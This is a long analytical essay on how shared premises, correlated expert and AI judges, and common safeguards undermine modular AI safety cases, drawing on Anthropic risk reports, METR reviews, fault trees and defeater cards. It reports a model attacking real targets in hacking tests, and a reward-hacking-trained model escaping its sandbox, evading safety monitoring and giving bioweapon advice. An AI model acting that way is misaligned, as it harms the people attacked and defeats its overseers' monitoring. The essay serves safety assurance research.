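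The result gave some evidence about hacking ability, but the evidence about conduct was more important. In April, Anthropic had rated the misalignment risk from Mythos Preview "very low", though higher than for earlier models. It already knew that the model would sometimes take misaligned actions to finish a difficult task, but did not think this greatly increased the risk of serious harm. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a commentary published on the blog ai.rud.is (2026), names AISI's test as the immediate cause of the rating's increase to "low" in August.

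Anthropic's report has no chapter or rating for hacking, so a test of hacking could change only the ratings for other risks. In the running example, the developer would have to deliberately transfer the result from C to M. If the team responsible for C filed it as "challenge attempted, safeguards off, no harm", the team responsible for M might never see the evidence that mattered most to them.

There are reasons to discount that evidence. Hacking tests are unusually likely to produce this behaviour because they reward persistence and finding ways around obstacles, and testers run them thousands of times. The model may also have thought its targets were fictional. AISI's incident report, quoted by Willison, leaves it uncertain how far Mythos 5 recognised that it was acting against real people.

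Later experiments weaken that excuse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid, and it frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. AISI (2026) found that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues saw similar results in models from other companies. They advise testers to treat bad conduct as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

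An experiment by Anthropic gives another reason to think that a model's behavior in hacking tests is relevant to other modules. The company trained a model on 80 flawed environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems, tried to evade safety monitoring, and gave advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. Flaws in training could therefore be a common cause of failures in B, C and M, though Anthropic exaggerated the flaws on purpose in this experiment.

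Nine of 43 runs, about 21%, is a high rate, but it comes from one kind of task under unusual conditions. Moving the rating by one step seems reasonable. It is less clear what would justify moving it back. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of the test. If awareness explains most of it, module M's score could improve with a model that is no safer in use.

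## Expert panels, reviewers and AI graders as shared judges

When Anthropic raised its misalignment rating by one step, people at the company had to judge how much weight to give nine bad runs out of 43, because no test score could settle that. Every module depends on judgments like this, and the same people or models often make them for several modules.

### Where judgement enters a module

A real module needs judgement at more points than the expert panel covers in the running example. Someone has to choose the threat scenarios, set the thresholds, estimate probabilities, grade the model's answers and approve the result.

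According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated the risk from novel biological weapons in August 2026 by putting the chance that a given threat actor tries to develop one at 1% to 10%, the chance that the attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon at 5% to 20% per decade. The company cites overall estimates from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which match the lowest and highest figures if there are ten such actors. The top of that range is 400 times the bottom. If one group of experts supplied all three figures and was too optimistic by a factor of two each time, the total would be eight times too low. Three independent groups would be less likely to err in the same direction at every step.

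Thresholds also depend on judgement, and developers revise them. The August report lists updated thresholds for two risks, automated AI research and novel weapons. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold or find a way to ignore it.

Under Anthropic's policy, internal specialists draft the risk report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide for every kind of risk whether the assessment is adequate. The same two people propose changes to the policy, which the board must approve, and the officer also interprets it. If these two were too lenient, every module would be affected, so the table of shared premises should list approvers as well as classifiers.

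### Why the same reviewers recur

Few outsiders are qualified to review a risk report. Under Anthropic's policy, reviewers should know how evaluations can mislead, have reasons to be candid, and have no financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that there are no well-established organisations for this work.

METR has done much of this reviewing. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed a sabotage report on Opus 4.6, and in the spring it reviewed the chapter on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. In the autumn it reviewed two chapters of the August report, bringing the total to five reviews of Anthropic in just over a year. METR also tests models, and Anthropic cites METR's results as consistent with its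 own in the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the document that describes how the company tested them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) extended the work to several companies at once.

Reviewers can also make the same mistake because they read the same document. A second team working only from the internal report Jurkovic and colleagues used would have inherited any error in it.

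### The effective number of judges

Asking more people improves an estimate only to the extent that their errors differ. Suppose n judges each estimate the same quantity, their errors have the same variance (a measure of how widely they scatter), and any two judges' errors have correlation rho. A rho of 0 means that one judge's error tells nothing about another's, and a rho of 1 means that the errors rise and fall together exactly. The variance of the judges' average is then the variance for one judge, multiplied by (1 + (n − 1) × rho) and divided by n. With independent judges, it would simply be the variance for one judge divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judges:

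n / (1 + (n − 1) × rho)

For 16 judges with a correlation of 0.5, this is 16 / 8.5, or about 1.9.

| Judges | rho = 0 | rho = 0.2 | rho = 0.5 | rho = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 16 | 16 | 4.0 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

If the correlation between judges' errors is rho, the effective number of judges can't exceed 1/rho, however many are on the panel. At a correlation of 0.5, a panel of any size is equivalent to fewer than two judges whose errors are unrelated.

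The panel's disagreement doesn't reveal this, because an error that everyone shares moves all the answers together and leaves the spread unchanged. With 16 judges and a correlation of 0.5, a margin of error calculated from the spread of their answers would be about four times too small.

Work on multi-legged arguments at City University in London cites the history of measured physical constants as a warning about expert confidence. In 1941 the physicist Raymond Birge combined the best measurements of the speed of light into a recommended value of 299,776 kilometres per second, with a stated error of 4. The true value is 299,792, a difference of about four times the stated error. His 1929 recommendation, 299,796, had been closer. The measurements made between 1929 and 1941 came from teams in the United States and Germany using different methods, and they agreed well with one another.

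In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff examined this record and those of other constants, and found that physicists had consistently understated their errors. One suspected cause is that physicists keep looking for mistakes when their result disagrees with the accepted value, and stop when it agrees. This can correlate the errors of people who have never met. Better instruments corrected the accepted value for the speed of light within about ten years, but experts who estimate the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe may never get such a correction.

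### A survey of 16 staff

Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research to a dangerous degree. The model had saturated most of the relevant tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that this evidence was inadequate but agreed that the risk was very low.

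The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so Anthropic could not have distinguished sixteen people who each thought the chance was 40% from sixteen who thought it was zero.

Five of the 16 participants at first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of another threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and found no sign of strong pressure. But Anthropic followed up only on answers that implied higher risk, so the procedure could correct only errors that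 overstated risk.

The survey's wording could also have shifted all 16 answers in the same direction. Its title and opening line gave its purpose as ruling a higher risk level in or out, and the table with the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubts that people can judge AI's effect on their own work. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. An error like that would make a model look more capable than it is, whereas the wording would probably make it look less capable. Nobody has measured how far the two effects might cancel out.

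Anthropic's employees also share an outlook that differs from the public's. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of responding staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. The staff may well be right, since they see the models first, but if they are wrong, many of them will make the same mistake.

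METR recommended a larger sample, an answer option for chances below 1%, and more neutral wording. If the correlation between employees' errors is near 0.5, the larger sample would help least, because surveying 100 people instead of 16 would raise the effective number of independent respondents only from 1.9 to 2.0. Better questions could remove some of the shared error.

METR instead based its own agreement on its tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without credible reports that the model was automating any dangerous field of research. The evidence from public use is more independent than the tests, because METR both ran the tests and reviewed the conclusion.

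Anthropic connected this chapter to the rest of the report by treating AI research as an early indicator for every other kind of research, including work on weapons. METR thought this was probably correct but wanted an explicit argument for it. METR did not investigate the claim deeply because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and hacking.

### The same question in August

Staff surveys were in use before February, as Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 has a section on one. Anthropic surveyed 18 people for Mythos Preview in April 2026, according to *Autonomy Threat Models*, a summary of that model's system card.

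By August, Anthropic was asking whether its models could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or whether AI had doubled the pace of AI progress. Replacing the whole staff is much harder than replacing one entry-level researcher. Mowshowitz describes the evidence as a mixture of staff opinion, a trend in overall capability scores, and a new test called CoBench. CoBench measures how often a model finds the root cause of problems that Anthropic's researchers had already solved, excluding those that Mythos Preview handles reliably. Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and the internal Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its researchers would score about 85%.

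CoBench improves on the survey because a wrong diagnosis counts against the model regardless of staff opinion. Choosing the problems and setting the 85% bar still require judgement. The evidence for other fields was thinner, and the estimate that AI had sped up robotics research by 10% came from one interview.

In November, METR agreed with Anthropic's "low" rating for this risk but thought it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Drawing on extensive confidential data, METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that progress was about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the range of uncertainty at roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Because the threshold is a doubling, this evidence is consistent with the models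 having crossed it or still being some way below it.

Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already met it. Cotra is a colleague of the assessors and worked from the public version of those findings, so this is a second reading of the same evidence. Outsiders can do little better, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

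### Models as judges

Anthropic also uses its own models as judges in several parts of its safety case. Claude Sonnet 5 searched the contractors' conversations for biological misuse. According to Mowshowitz, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 monitor what other models do inside the company, Opus 4.8 reviews code changes, and a Mythos model checks whether training tasks reward power-seeking. Human researchers read about 50 of the flagged cases a week. The August report includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment.

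That review was substantive, and raised one of Mowshowitz's concerns, that a company which knows what its tests measure will tend to improve the scores more than the underlying behaviour. But a weakness common to Claude models could affect the search in module B, the monitoring in module M and the review of module M's argument. The two monitors also feed into the same second stage of filtering, which cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185 but discarded most of the real cases in two of Anthropic's tests.

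Barrett and colleagues proposed using language models to estimate confidence in the lowest-level claims of a safety case. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates and reasons anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. In their version, language models replace all the experts. They aimed to make the estimates reproducible and transparent, since others can rerun the procedure and read the reasons.

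Rerunning the simulated panel can show whether its answers are consistent, but a biased panel could give the same wrong answer every time. Checking accuracy requires claims whose truth later becomes known, and safety cases provide few of those. Giving one model ten expert roles may add little variety. If the errors of the ten simulated experts had a correlation of 0.9, the panel would be worth about 1.1 independent judges. The Delphi rounds make the answers converge, so the spread in the first round is a better guide to disagreement than the final consensus.

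Using models from different developers as judges only partly reduces the risk of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a job-applicant screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choices among three wrong answers would match a third of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and between more accurate models. A developer who picks the best available models as judges may therefore also be picking those most likely to make the same mistakes.

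*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) measured how shared errors affect a majority vote. On questions that models got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, including many that the vote got wrong. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority would be right 99.6% of the time.

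These percentages can't be used directly as values of rho in the formula. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, and answering exam questions is a different task from judging whether a transcript shows sabotage. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models tested got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000. Every model gave the same answer on one of these, and 36 of the 37 did on six more. Some of this agreement arose because the test itself was flawed, so some of the shared "errors" were not errors. When AI judges unanimously contradict an answer key, the developer should check the key too.

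### The case for shared experts

Shared judges make risk ratings more consistent. Mowshowitz doubts that "very low", "low" and "medium" risk have strict definitions. If module B's panel used "low" for one chance in a thousand and module M's panel used it for one in a hundred, nobody could compare the two ratings or say whether the total risk was acceptable. A single panel would at least mean roughly the same thing by "low" each time. Numerical definitions would provide some of the same consistency, but people would still have to decide which number fits the evidence.

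A reviewer who works on several modules can also carry knowledge from one to another. When METR reviewed the chapter on automated research, it drew on information from its earlier sabotage review that a new reviewer would not have had, including five passages missing from the public version and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. The AI Security Institute's hacking test changed the misalignment rating only because someone saw that it mattered outside its own field.

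But a reviewer can notice links only between fields they understand. METR reviewed the claim that AI research gives early warning for other fields, but lacked the expertise to test it against biology or hacking. Anthropic's policy allows it to split a report among outside reviewers by subject. That would supply the missing expertise, but a claim that spans several subjects would have no obvious reviewer unless Anthropic assigned it to someone.

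Consistency does not correct a wrong standard. If a panel is too lenient, its ratings for modules B and M will be consistent but too low, and comparing them will not reveal the mistake.

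## Finding shared dependencies in an assurance argument

A reviewer will struggle to find shared premises if the safety case has no place to record them. Most safety engineers draw their arguments as trees, which have no links between branches to show that they share a premise.

### How a tree hides sharing

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a common notation for these diagrams, puts the main claim at the top, the evidence at the bottom, and context and assumptions in boxes at the side. In a strict tree, each item supports only one item above it. If modules B and M both use the same test report, it has to appear as two leaves with no line between them. Authors could draw two lines to a single leaf instead, but a large diagram soon becomes hard to follow, and lines can't be drawn between modules in separate documents.

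A shared premise can also be easy to miss when it appears only in a context note. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues use a hypothetical insulin pump as their example in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*. The argument has one branch for each of five hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, electric shock, infection and allergic reaction. The pump's design documentation appears once, as a note near the top. If that documentation describes an old version of the pump, all five branches may be wrong, but someone who checks only the infection branch won't see the note.

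### Names, side-claims and a register

The simplest fix is to give each premise one identifier and use it wherever a module relies on that premise. If modules B and M both cite "P3", a text search finds both places, even if the two writing teams describe the premise differently.

The identifier has to stand for an exact statement. Module C may need the weights to be safe from criminal groups, while module M needs them to be safe from the model itself. If both statements were labelled "weight security", readers could take evidence for one as support for the other. With separate, unlinked labels, they could miss that one broken access control would make both statements false. The developer can avoid both mistakes by giving every statement and control its own identifier and listing under each statement the controls it depends on.

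An argument that relies on two safeguards should also include a side-claim that they will not fail together. In module B, it might read: "No single setting, account or person can disable both the classifier and the later review." This is easier to check than "the two are independent", because an engineer can go through the settings one at a time. It also gives critics a specific claim to challenge. Barrett and colleagues mention, as a limitation of their calculation, that their three emergency steps might share staff and budget. As a side-claim, the same point would have its own place in the argument and its own confidence value.

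A register then lists every premise once, with all the modules that use it. Feakins and colleagues recommend a similar tool, the hazard log, in which an organisation tracks each hazard and the actions it is taking against it. Someone reading a hazard log can look up what protects against a given harm. A register sorted by premise lets the same reader look up which harms a given failure would expose. For the running example, it might begin like this:

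| Identifier | Premise | Modules | What would cast doubt on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Nobody can copy the weights without permission | B, C, M | An unexplained large data transfer |
| P2 | The classifiers screen all customer traffic and block harmful requests | B, C | A harmful test request that gets an answer |
| P3 | The testers brought out the most the model can do | B, C, M | A higher score with better prompts |
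| P4 | The expert panel judges soundly | B, M | A confident forecast by the panel that proves wrong |
| P5 | No single setting disables both classifier and review | B, C | A route to the model with neither blocks nor flags |

### A separate argument about confidence

Hawkins and colleagues propose linking a safety argument, which covers only the system and its hazards, to a separate confidence argument, which gives reasons to believe the safety argument. They connect the two by marking three kinds of link in the diagram: from a claim to its sub-claims, from the argument to its context, and from a claim to its evidence. For each marked link, they give reasons to accept it, list the known gaps in their knowledge, and argue that the remaining gaps are tolerable.

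Hawkins and colleagues discuss two gaps in the assurance of the pump's design document. The word processor might have corrupted the file, or someone might have supplied the wrong version. Once the people writing a safety case have listed such gaps for every branch, they can compare them. Hawkins and colleagues recommend checking whether several lines of argument "share common underlying assurance deficits", their term for these gaps. A modular safety case needs this check, but the paper gives no procedure for it and does not carry it out for the pump.

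The pump example may also contain a hidden dependency. Hawkins and colleagues tolerate the risk of a corrupted document partly because tests of the finished pump would reveal the error. But if the testers took their expected results from the same document, a pump built to the wrong design could pass. Littlewood and Wright found the same weakness in software tests that rely on a faulty specification.

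Hawkins and colleagues concede that writing a confidence argument for every link in a large safety case may be impractical, and they suggest starting with the links that matter most for reducing risk. In a modular case, someone has to choose those links for all the modules together. Otherwise, a premise that three modules share could be left out each time because it is only moderately important in each module.

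### The miscalibrated equipment and the hasty approver

*Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* (Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna, 2025) starts from a real failure of this kind. After a safety case was released, engineers discovered that a piece of test equipment had been out of calibration. This cast doubt on every result obtained with it, and those results were scattered across the argument tree. The engineers could not use the diagram to find them all or to judge how much confidence in the main claim remained.

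Their method builds on a version of GSN that attaches two numbers to each piece of evidence: how likely the evidence is to be correct, and how strongly it would support the claim if it were. In one example, two pieces of evidence support the claim that an algorithm is correct. The developers are 90% confident in their test results, but even correct results would give the claim only 17% support. They are 50% confident in an unreviewed mathematical proof, which would give full support if correct. If each piece can support the claim on its own, the combined confidence is 1 − (1 − 0.90 × 0.17) × (1 − 0.50 × 1), or about 58%.

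Engineers can then do a sensitivity analysis, changing one number at a time to see where more work would help. Making the test results certain would add less than one percentage point to the total. Raising confidence in the proof to 90% would bring it to about 92%, so the developers should have the proof reviewed. But this analysis misses a fault that lowers many numbers at once.

To find such faults, Hobbs and colleagues attached labels to the evidence in a safety case for a train control system. The system reads the train's speed, position and permission to proceed, then controls the power and brakes. A separate monitor stops the train if it detects an unsafe command. The safety case had 58 claims, 42 pieces of evidence and five boxes explaining how claims were divided. The labels recorded:

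- who produced each piece of evidence and who approved it
- the serial numbers of the equipment used
- the times of submission and approval
- the length of the document and how formal it was
- whether the approver had reviewed the content or only confirmed that colleagues had followed the right process

A program searched the labels for unapproved documents, approvals that came too quickly, and people who had approved many documents in a short time. It flagged a 29-page verification report that Jane Green had approved 2 hours and 52 minutes after it was submitted. The program then lowered the confidence assigned to everything else Green had approved and recalculated the whole tree. Confidence in the top-level claim fell by 67.68%, because Green had approved almost all the verification reports.

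Hobbs and colleagues work with ratios, so the figure is best read as a proportion. A claim that had deserved 60% confidence would now deserve about 19%. The figure's two decimal places mean little, and they warn against false precision and treat the confidence values as starting points to vary. They do not state how far the program lowered the confidence value for each report, although the result depends largely on the size of those reductions. They tested the method on a realistic but artificial safety case and have not yet tried it on a real one.

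The quick approval was also only weak evidence of a careless review, since less than three hours for 29 pages still allows about six minutes a page, which may be enough for a careful reader. A false alarm does little harm, though, because a colleague can ask how Green checked the report or review it again. The more useful finding was that one person was responsible for most of the verification, which would matter even if Green had taken a week over every document. A developer can search for such concentrations without waiting for a suspicious approval.

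An AI developer would need some different labels, such as the elicitation recipe, the scoring script, the model that graded the answers and the company that built the test environment. The company label would have grouped the four hacking tests in which Anthropic's models reached the open internet.

### Minimal cut sets

A search by label finds candidate shared dependencies, and a fault tree helps to decide which of them matter. H. A. Watson of Bell Laboratories developed fault trees in 1962 to study the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, is a standard text on the method. The analyst starts from a failure and works backwards to its causes, joining them with "or" if any one is enough and with "and" if all must occur.

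A cut set is a combination of failures that is enough to defeat a claim. It is minimal if every failure in it is necessary, so that taking one away would leave the claim standing. Leaving the expert panel aside for the moment, suppose module B holds if weight security holds, elicitation was sound, and either the classifier or a later review of the logs works. The module then has three minimal cut sets:

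- {weight security}
- {elicitation}
- {classifier, review}

The combination {weight security, classifier} also defeats the module, but it is not minimal because losing weight security alone is enough. Analysts usually examine single-element sets first, because nothing backs up the one element they contain.

Now suppose that one setting can switch off both the classifier and the review, as happened with the contractors' traffic at Anthropic. Each safeguard can then fail for its own reasons or because of the setting. Both fail if

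(classifier or setting) and (review or setting),

which simplifies to

(classifier and review) or setting.

The module now has a fourth minimal cut set, {setting}. One mistake in that setting can defeat two layers of protection that looked independent, although neither the classifier nor the review has become less effective.

If a classifier fails 5% of the time and a review fails 10% of the time, and the failures are independent, both safeguards fail together 0.5% of the time. If both also depend on a setting that is wrong 1% of the time, and a wrong setting disables both, the chance of losing both rises to 1% + 99% × 0.5%, or about 1.5%. This is about three times as high.

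An analyst who knows about the setting can still mistakenly draw it as two separate leaves, one under each safeguard. The classifier then appears to fail 5.95% of the time and the review 10.9%, and multiplying these rates gives a joint failure rate of only 0.65%.

| Treatment of the setting | Chance that both safeguards fail |
|---|---|
| Left out | 0.50% |
| Drawn as two separate leaves | 0.65% |
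| Given one identifier and counted once | 1.5% |

Some fault-tree programs can't handle an event that appears in several places, so the analyst also has to check that the software treats every occurrence as the same event.

The same method can rank the premises of all three modules. In the table below, modules B and C share the setting and use the later review as a backup for their classifiers.

| Premise | Modules defeated if only this premise fails | Number |
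|---|---|---|
| Weight security | B, C, M | 3 |
| Elicitation | B, C, M | 3 |
| Setting for classifiers and review | B, C | 2 |
| Expert panel | B, M | 2 |
| Misuse classifiers | none, while the review works | 0 |

Without the review, a failure of the classifiers would defeat two modules, B and C. The setting that controls the classifiers was missing from the original table of premises, but it now ranks above them.

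The cut sets for a failure of all three modules include weight security alone, elicitation alone, and the setting and panel together. If the setting fails, it defeats B and C, and if the panel fails, it defeats B and M. Someone working on a single module would probably miss this pair, because module C does not use the panel and module M does not use the setting.

The ranking treats every defeat as complete, although a theft of the weights would affect only some of the routes to harm in module M. It also ignores how likely each premise is to be false. A premise that defeats two modules and has a 10% chance of being false defeats 0.2 modules on average, while one that defeats three modules and has a 1% chance of being false defeats 0.03. A developer worried mainly about simultaneous failures should start from the number of modules a premise defeats, and one worried about average damage should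 multiply that number by the probability that the premise is false.

### Defeaters linked to every claim they affect

Cut sets cover failures the analyst has already put in the tree. Many dependencies are discovered later, when someone raises a doubt about one module and nobody passes it on to the others. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard form for recording such doubts. They reviewed 46 papers, drew up 16 criteria for good documentation and arranged the form around six questions: what, why, who, when, where and how. Each card has a unique identifier, a version number and a status, such as open or mitigated.

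The most important field for finding shared premises lists the parts of the argument that the defeater affects. Gohar and colleagues point out that one defeater can affect several parts and set off further defeaters elsewhere, which can reveal hidden dependencies. They suggest starting with the claim that the defeater directly challenges and working outwards. Other fields record the event that would trigger the problem and the source of the doubt, such as an expert review or incident database.

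One of the two worked examples is a drone that avoids other aircraft by combining radar, cameras and radio signals. Its safety argument treated the sensors as backups for one another, but according to the card, combining badly calibrated sensors magnifies the errors they have in common. The card thus identifies a false assumption of independence within a single claim. The other example also lists only one affected claim, so neither shows how well the form traces a doubt across an argument.

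The drone example also shows why claims need fixed identifiers. Gohar and colleagues call the challenged claim G1.2 in their text and C3.2 on the card, with slightly different wording. A person can see that these are the same claim, but a program searching for G1.2 would miss the card.

Links between defeaters and claims matter more under Assurance 2.0, which Barrett and colleagues use, because an unsettled defeater means that the claim it challenges, and every claim above it, counts as unsupported. A doubt about elicitation that is linked to all three modules would therefore leave all three unsupported. If the developer linked it only to module C, modules B and M would still appear to be supported.

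Barrett and colleagues also offer a checklist of 19 questions for people writing a safety case about hacking. One, headed "Safety Case Interaction", is whether the assumptions in separate safety cases are compatible. They suggest, for example, comparing a safety case for an AI system with one for the infrastructure around it. This would catch a contradiction, such as an assumption in one module that the developer keeps logs for 30 days and an assumption in another that it deletes them after seven. It would not necessarily catch a shared premise, because two modules that rely on the same false assumption are compatible. It would help to also ask which assumptions appear in more than one safety case and what happens if they are false.

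They leave open how to deal with defeaters that depend on one another, but describe four ways this can happen. One defeater may make another more likely to be justified. A single investigation may settle both. Fixing one may make the other irrelevant, and some may make sense only as a group. Their list of defeaters includes a plausible example of the first kind. A panel of simulated experts put the chance that developers have incentives not to shut a system down at 67%, and the chance that evaluators choose biased tasks under pressure at 66%. If the two defeaters are independent, the chance that both are justified is 44%. If commercial pressure lies behind both, it could be as high as 66%.

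The gap also affects the order in which a developer investigates doubts. Barrett and colleagues prioritize each doubt, or defeater, by adding the probability that it is justified to the confidence the developer would gain by refuting it, then dividing by the effort needed to investigate it. Each quantity can have its own weight. The formula assumes that the defeaters are independent.

Suppose a doubt about elicitation has a probability of 0.30, a gain of 0.08 in each of three modules and an effort of 0.5. With equal weights, it scores 0.76 in each module. A doubt that concerns only module C, with a probability of 0.35 and the same gain and effort, scores 0.86, so the team for module C would examine it first. Counting the gain in all three modules raises the elicitation doubt's score to 1.08 and puts it ahead. Barrett and colleagues propose building a small safety case with dependent defeaters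 and comparing ways to rank the defeaters.

### A case study with two hazards

The case study by Feakins and colleagues is a useful test because it addresses two kinds of harm in one GSN argument. The top-level claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. One branch deals with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the other with deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's goals. Each branch covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

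This layout makes comparison easier than separate documents would. A reader can compare the development controls for weapons with those for deception and look for the same method in both. The notation also includes the marks that Hawkins and colleagues use to attach confidence arguments, so there was a place to record a shared weakness.

At least one method addresses both hazards. Deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Feakins and colleagues cite a result in which it cut scheming, a model's covert pursuit of its own goals, from over 10% to under 1%. They also propose using it to reduce the remaining risk that a model gives harmful answers about weapons. They do not mention that a flaw in deliberative alignment would weaken both branches of the argument.

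The overlap is harder to spot because the evidence in the diagram cites two different papers on deliberative alignment. Guan and colleagues introduced the method, and Schoen and colleagues tested it against scheming. Someone checking for repeated sources would find two different titles and could miss the connection. Giving the method its own identifier would make the overlap visible even when the documents differ.

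Feakins and colleagues meant the case study to illustrate a basic argument covering a system's whole life, not to analyse dependencies. The case study is still a warning that putting two hazards in one diagram does not make their shared premises visible. Someone has to label the methods behind the evidence and then search for repeats.

### Causes without a label

Hobbs and colleagues found labelling tedious even for 42 pieces of evidence, especially the dates and times. They expect it to be less work in practice, since a company's document system already records who wrote and approved each file. An AI developer's systems may likewise record which script scored a test, but they are less likely to record that two teams learned their prompting methods from the same colleague.

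The list of possible labels is also "potentially endless", as Hobbs and colleagues put it. They ask whether it should include the supplier of each piece of equipment, and then the supplier of that equipment's components. For an AI developer, the chain could run from a classifier to its base model, then to the training data and the company that collected it. A rough way to decide where to stop is to ask whether anyone can write down a defeater, the same test that kept arithmetic out of the table of premises.

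People can also defeat the search on purpose, so it depends on people who want to find problems. Hobbs and colleagues admit that an approver who knows the program flags quick approvals can leave a report unread for two days and then sign it. Gohar and colleagues describe a similar risk with their cards, on which a developer might record many trivial doubts and omit the serious ones.

A shared cause that nobody has thought of is even harder to find. Hobbs and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that has learned to obey traffic lights over many hours in the United States and Europe, then encounters a horizontal light with square lamps in Québec. All the earlier tests share a limitation, but nobody would have thought to label them by lamp shape.

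A list of known problems is useful but limited. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) sorts published defeaters into seven broad categories. One type, "interdependencies", covers cases such as an electrical fault that disables several parts of a drone's ground station. Another, "unknown unknowns", acknowledges that the list is incomplete, but reviewers can't use it to identify what is missing. Gohar and colleagues warn that fixed categories may limit people's creativity in finding new defeaters. They also drew on only six safety arguments from ten papers, all about physical systems that contain software.

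Outsiders can add causes that the developer's staff would not think of. Barrett and colleagues recommend three rounds of challenge: by the team itself, by colleagues who did not work on the safety case, and by third parties. They compare third parties to a prosecutor, whose bias is opposite to the defence's. They cite a case in which outside reviewers found that a missile defence system could launch by accident. One person involved said the reviewers found this partly because they had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

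Using two separate teams of challengers also gives a rough estimate of how many shared premises both have missed. Suppose one team finds 12 shared premises, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second team has then found half of the first team's premises. If it also found half of all the shared premises, the total is about 20. The two lists together contain 16, so about four remain undiscovered. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to find the same obvious premises, which is likely when they have similar training.

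The advantage of incident records is that they can reveal a common cause before anyone knows what it is. In the worked example, if the review and the classifier fail independently, the review should fail in 10% of the cases where the classifier fails. With the shared setting, it fails in about 25% of them. A developer that kept count could notice the excess and look for the cause.

Serious failures are rare, which makes a shared setting hard to detect from failure records. Among 20 classifier failures, the developer would expect two joint failures without the setting and five with it. Without the setting, five or more would occur only about 4% of the time, so 20 cases would be enough to raise suspicion. But if the percentages are yearly rates for one product, collecting 20 cases would take more than 300 years. Developers would have to pool records across many products and companies, or count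 near misses as well. Even then, the count could be too low, because a setting that switches off logging also prevents the failures it causes from being recorded.

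## Diversifying, strengthening or accepting a shared dependency

A developer that finds a shared premise can add a different safeguard, strengthen the shared one, monitor it and suspend every module that depends on it when it fails, or accept the risk and say so in the safety case.

Adding a different safeguard makes sense when one is available that fails for other reasons. Module B could back up its classifier with a rule that only vetted laboratories may ask about certain pathogens, which would still work if the classifier misread a request. Strengthening suits a premise with no good substitute, such as weight security. Watching for failures and suspending the module works when a failure shows up quickly and the developer can limit the damage, as when a wrong setting switches off the classifiers. It does little against weight theft, because suspending a module doesn't bring back the stolen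 copy.

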